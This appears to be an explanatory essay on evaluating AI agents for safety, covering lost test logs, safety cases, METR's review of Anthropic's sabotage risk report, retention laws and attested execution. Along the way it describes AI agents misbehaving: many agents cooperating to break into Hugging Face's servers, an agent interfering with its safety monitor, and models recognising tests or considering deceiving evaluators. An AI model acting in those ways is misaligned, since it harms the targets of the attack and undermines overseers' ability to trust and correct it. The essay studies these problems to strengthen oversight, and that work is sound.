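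The investigators couldn't rerun the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. Before the investigation, METR had argued that outside experts should be able to run the models involved in such incidents and reproduce the behavior in similar situations. With access, the investigators could have tested how often the agents would cooperate in an attack, or whether they would have done something worse under other conditions. They couldn't answer those questions from the July transcripts, which record only one set of circumstances.

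But a rerun could not have established what happened in July. The attack depended on which agents were running at the same time, which of them found the board, and whose credentials were exposed on the internet. Another 1,200 agents might never find one another, or might attack a different company. Even if they broke into a replica of Hugging Face's servers, their transcripts would not show which files the first agents had opened, so Hugging Face would still need the July records.

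## What a safety case should require when logs are missing

Courts usually deal with lost evidence after a dispute has begun, but a developer can settle most of the same questions in its safety case before it runs a test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Safety cases come from engineering. In 1988 a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that each operator submit a written argument to a regulator explaining why its platform was safe, instead of only following fixed rules. Nuclear plants and railways have similar documents, and researchers have since adapted the method to AI.

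### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that someone can check. The made-up developer's main claim might be that its agent is safe enough for office work. One smaller claim supporting it is that the agent does harm in fewer than one in a hundred attempts at the 30 scenarios, and the evidence is the run of 300 clean attempts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, which here includes the calculation of the 1.0% limit and the assumption that the scenarios resemble the agent's future work.

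A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. A rerun that produces ten harmful actions contradicts the claim. If the agent recognized the test, the original count of zero harmful actions may be accurate but is a poor guide to how the agent behaves in real use, which weakens the step from evidence to claim. A lost log casts doubt on the evidence because nobody can check the original count, though the claim may still be true and the reasoning sound.

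METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how reviewers handle such doubts. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. The company examined nine ways this might happen and made three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

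METR sorted its objections into critical issues, which would probably change the conclusion, significant issues, which would create real uncertainty about a claim but leave the conclusion in place, and minor issues, which were very unlikely to matter. The final review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. One significant issue was that Opus 4 might have learned to recognize tests without writing any reasoning about it. METR thought this cast meaningful doubt on Anthropic's argument, which relied heavily on an assessment of the model's behavior. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

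Reviewers could grade a lost log on the same scale. The loss is minor if several other tests support the same claim, and critical if the logged test was the only support. METR also recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical to its conclusion. A developer should do this before any log goes missing, because afterwards it has a motive to call the missing evidence unimportant.

Small doubts can add up to a large one. If a safety case needs several claims to be true, and d_i is the probability that claim i is false, then

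P(all claims true) ≥ 1 − Σ d_i.

Suppose a reviewer sees a 1% chance that the developer tested the wrong model, a 2% chance that the scenarios were broken, a 2% chance that the grader missed harm, and a 5% chance that the agent's rate of harm is too high despite a clean result. These add up to 10%, so the reviewer can be at least 90% confident in the safety case. If the log is lost and the chances of broken scenarios and missed harm rise to 20% and 15%, that minimum falls to 59%. A rerun with readable transcripts could bring both chances back down.

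It can't do the same for every claim that the lost log supported.

| Claim in the safety case | What the lost log contributed | What could answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the model it released | settings and model name | a checksum of the weights from the time of the test |
| The scenarios gave the agent a real chance to do harm | transcripts with working tools and few refusals | new transcripts from the same scenarios |
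| The grader recognized harm | outputs that someone could regrade | the old grader's verdicts on new transcripts, checked by hand |
| The developer reported every attempt | start times and error records | billing records or an outsider's register of runs |
| The original run contained no harmful action | the transcripts | a backup, or an exact regeneration that matches deposited hashes |

### What current rules require developers to keep

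The European Union has the most detailed rules. Companies can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

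According to the Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must normally send a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The report must include all the results relevant to the model's serious risks and an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more random samples, the company must supply enough of them.

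The company must keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The code doesn't explicitly require it to keep the full logs that long. But keeping them would be wise, because a company that has deleted them can't supply more random samples of the original run.

Five samples can expose a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. If the agent refused to engage in 90 of 300 attempts, five random transcripts would include at least one refusal 83% of the time. If it did harm in only one attempt, they would include that attempt less than 2% of the time. The five samples would also survive if the company later lost its logs, and an investigator could use them to test a regenerated log, but the test would be weak. Even if all five matched exactly, up to 45% of the other transcripts could still differ, at 95% confidence.

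New York considered a rule better suited to reruns. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the state's RAISE Act, would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. They could have complied with a good manifest and a table of results, without keeping any transcripts.

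The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the old article, so even that duty is gone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the results. If they redact anything from these documents, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. A new state office may consider further reporting requirements.

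California's SB 53 has nearly the same wording. AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has the same duty to publish summaries and the same five-year rule for redacted information. If a developer publishes the summary "0 harmful actions in 300 attempts" and redacts nothing, neither state's redaction rule requires it to keep anything more.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | How long | Full logs? |
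|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | detailed description of evaluations and results | 10 years after the model goes on the market | no, but it must supply random samples |
| RAISE Act, first version | enough detail to repeat the tests, and the results | deployment plus 5 years | no |
| RAISE Act, final version | unredacted versions of what it redacted | 5 years | no |
| SB 53 | unredacted versions of what it redacted | 5 years | no |

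Both state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore break the law by presenting a rerun's transcripts as the originals if the test concerned such a risk. In New York, the penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million for a first violation. The hypothetical test would rarely concern a catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

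The newest commitments are in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies write their own controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews, according to *Self-policing, internal checks* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will hire the auditors by December 31, and that standards for the controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January.

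Outside audits would fill a gap, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. But auditors who start work in the new year can examine a test from the previous spring only if its logs still exist. The January standards would be a good place to set a minimum retention period for logs.

### Before the test

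None of these rules covers what a developer should do about a lost log. The requirements below are therefore a proposal, based largely on the practices of drug regulators and forensic laboratories. They would apply to any test that a safety case cites, but not to every informal trial.

Before the first attempt, the developer should write a **manifest** that lists everything needed to identify and repeat the run, with a checksum for each file. It should cover the weights, tokenizer, chat template, system prompt, scenarios, tools, harness, grader, serving engine, GPU type, numerical precision, temperature and seeds. The developer should store the manifest apart from the log so that one accident can't destroy both.

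Before the run, the developer sends the manifest's hash to someone outside the team, such as its auditor. It sends the hash of each transcript on the day the run ends. The auditor numbers every run when the developer registers it, so if the safety case mentions only runs 1 and 3, the auditor can ask about run 2. The developer also keeps a second copy of the log on a separate system.

**A written rerun rule.** The developer decides in advance how many reruns it will make if it loses the log, and what result would be good enough. The rerun should be large enough to support the claim without help from the old summary. For a claim that the agent does harm in fewer than 1% of attempts, at 95% confidence, the developer could choose any of these rules:

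| Harmful actions allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

An agent with a true harmful-action rate of 1% would pass each of these tests less than 5% of the time, if attempts are independent. The longer tests cost more to run but fail fewer good agents. The developer should still investigate any harmful action that the rule allows.

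The rule should treat favorable and unfavorable summaries differently, because a developer has little reason to invent an unfavorable one. If the old summary reports harmful actions, the developer adds those actions and attempts to the new count. If it reports none, the developer keeps the figure on record, but the safety case doesn't depend on it.

### After a loss

The developer should tell everyone who relied on the result, including its auditor and any regulator that received it. Five business days would be a reasonable limit, since EU companies have the same time to pass on an updated model report once they have approved it. The developer also attaches a notice to the old summary wherever it has published it. For the made-up test, the first notice and its later update might together read:

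> A disk failure on March 3 destroyed the transcripts of run 1, along with 40 unrelated files. We had no backup. The summary of run 1 recorded 0 harmful actions in 300 attempts, but nobody can now check it. We repeated the test once, on March 20, as run 2. The checksum of the weights matched the one in run 1's manifest. Run 2 had 0 harmful actions in 300 attempts, and its transcripts are available to our auditor.

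Each sentence in that notice needs support. Someone outside the testing team should establish the cause of the loss from disk records, deletion schedules and access logs. Interviews may also help. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers to its questions, to check for misrepresentations. It had completed only one such interview when it published its review, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

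Staff members' memories are a poor substitute for lost transcripts. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An honest general answer can thus turn out to be wrong when someone checks the details, and some of those details can no longer be checked once the logs are lost.

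To show that the rerun tested the same model, the developer compares its current files with the manifest and runs the output checks described earlier. It reports every rerun, including any that crashed, and stores the new logs under their own run number and date.

While the rerun is under way, the safety case cannot rely on the lost test. If the loss is minor, the developer can carry on as before. If it is critical and the agent is already in use, the developer could take away the agent's permission to delete records until the new result is in, which is a minor inconvenience for a test that takes a few days.

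### Four versions of the example

Suppose a developer loses its log in a disk failure. It reports the loss, confirms that the model's weights match the manifest, and reruns the test once under its written rule. An outside evaluator reads the 300 new transcripts and finds that the tools worked, the model rarely refused, and it took no harmful actions.

The safety result stands, so the developer can still claim that the agent does harm in fewer than 1% of attempts at these scenarios, but should cite run 2 as the evidence. The claim is weaker for similar but untested scenarios, where the upper limit on the rate of harm is 2.3% if the correlation within scenarios is 0.3. The statement that run 1 was clean stays in the record as an unverified report, which matters little because the safety case no longer depends on it.

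If the model has been retired and its weights are gone as well as the log, nobody can run the test again. Suppose a reviewer initially thought the agent was equally likely to be harmless or to have a 1% rate of harmful behavior. The old summary would raise the probability that it is harmless to about 87% if the reviewer had 90% trust in the summary, or about 66% with 50% trust. Neither figure is enough for a safety case that depends on this test alone.

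The result can't support any new decision unless the decision is based mainly on other evidence. This matters even for a model that nobody uses, because developers sometimes defend a new model by comparing it with an old one. The EU code allows a company to argue that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, if it justifies the choice of reference. If the evidence for the reference model's safety depends on a lost log, the same doubt applies to the new model. The developer should test the new model directly instead.

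If a model is no longer publicly available but the provider still has its weights, the provider can give an evaluator private access, and the first verdict may then apply.

In the case of the switched-off monitor, the logs were lost after a known failure. The old summary records one harmful action, no transcripts survive, and a rerun on the same weights showed no harmful actions.

The failure still counts. With one harmful action in 600 attempts, the developer can claim a rate below 1%, since the upper limit is about 0.8%, but it can't claim that the agent never interferes with its monitor. A rate of one in 600 would mean about 1,700 such acts in a million attempts, so the developer should move the monitor to a machine the agent can't reach and test whether that works.

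If the transcripts disappeared after staff knew about the failure, a reviewer should assume the worst plausible account of it unless the developer provides good evidence that the disappearance had an innocent cause. An outsider should run any further tests.

The developer has told its customers that the agent never reached the real internet during testing. The transcripts are gone, and the agent stays inside its sealed-off machine in a rerun.

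Logs from a rerun don't establish the claim, because it is about the original run. The developer should withdraw it, or restate it as "we have found no record of an incident" and say which records it searched. METR made a similar recommendation about claims that nobody found a concerning incident. It said Anthropic should make them more convincing by putting more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and by sharing them with reviewers.

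The developer may be able to support the claim with other records. If a firewall on a separate system logged every outgoing connection during the test and shows none, that is good evidence that the agent stayed inside, even without transcripts. The firewall log would have to cover the whole run, and the agent must not have been able to alter it. The EU code recognizes that companies need to collect such records early, noting in one of its introductory principles that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it.

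### Objections to keeping the logs

The cost of storing logs is the easiest objection to answer. If a full log takes up 5 gigabytes and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping the log for ten years would cost $12. If the test had 300 attempts, each using 2.5 million tokens (the limit in AISI's case study), and a million tokens cost a dollar, rerunning it would cost $750. The comparison is less favorable for a company that keeps everything its agents do, but a safety case cites only a small part of that.

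Some logs are dangerous to keep. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may produce working instructions, which could be stolen from any stored copy. The developer can reduce this risk with a sealed deposit, which means encrypting the log, giving the file to an outside custodian, and dividing the key so that nobody can open the file alone.

The division has to allow for accidents, because an encrypted log with a lost key is a lost log. One method gives three people a share each and needs any two of them to open the file. Suppose the key is the number 5. The developer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as

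y = 5 + 3x,

and gives one point on it to each person: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Two people can draw the line through their points and find where it crosses the axis. One person can't, because lines in every direction pass through a single point. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing at all about the key.) The developer, its auditor and a public body could hold one share each. The file would survive the loss of any one share, and the developer couldn't open it secretly.

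If keeping even an encrypted copy seems too dangerous, an outside expert could read the transcripts before the developer destroys them and sign a record of what they contained. This record would be much less useful than a log, since nobody could go back to the transcripts to check something it left out. It may still be the right choice for a few tests.

Privacy is usually a smaller problem, because most test scenarios involve invented people. But an agent that reaches a real system may copy real people's data into its transcript, and a privacy law may then require the developer to erase it. Because each transcript has its own hash, the developer can delete one without weakening the proof for the others. The developer should record what it deleted and why, and count that attempt as missing if it has no verified record of the outcome.

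Trade secrets justify limiting who reads a log, but not destroying it. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions of its risk report, along with unredacted sample data from earlier tests. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and let Anthropic check its review before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR could then tell the public that the company had marked its redactions accurately and had reasonable grounds for them. An auditor could inspect evaluation logs on similar terms.

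The most serious objection is that there seems to be little point in storing the original transcripts if anyone who doubts the result can run the test again. The first version of the RAISE Act fits this view, since it called for enough detail to repeat the tests. The view is largely right for claims about how often the model does harm, as the first verdict shows.

In practice, few outsiders can repeat the tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's report on these two models. Some depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public service didn't offer. The analysis found similar practices across the industry. Access can also end suddenly. In June 2026, an American export-control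 order led Anthropic to shut down both models for every user until July.

Reading a stored log also takes far fewer resources than testing again, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. In their example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. If a reviewer thinks of a new question after the test, such as whether the agent considered deception, they may be able to answer it from a stored log within hours.

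Logs are most worth keeping if the safety case includes claims about what happened in the run, or if the test produced a result that may not happen again.

### Proving that a run took place as described

Most of these safeguards still depend on the developer to run the test honestly. Attested execution reduces that dependence. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. The developer loads the weights, harness and scenarios into this area. The processor hashes everything it has loaded, runs the test and signs a statement linking those hashes to the hash of the finished log. It signs with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip, and an auditor can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

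The auditor can confirm which weights produced the log without seeing them. The evaluator can also keep its scenarios secret from the developer, which makes it harder for the developer to train the model on them.

The method requires everyone to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection of several such processors. The signature covers only what happened inside the protected area, so a false reply from an outside tool would go into the log like any other. Nor is the signature evidence that the scenarios were good or that the grader worked. A developer could also make five attested runs and show the auditor only one.

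To help with that last problem, the software in the protected area could encrypt the finished log, send it to the outside custodian and wait for a receipt before it shows the developer any score. The developer could not then discard a bad run after seeing the result, and the custodian's copy would survive a later disk failure on the developer's machines. The developer could still cut the power during a run that seemed to be going badly, so the auditor should register each run at the start and ask about any that never finished.
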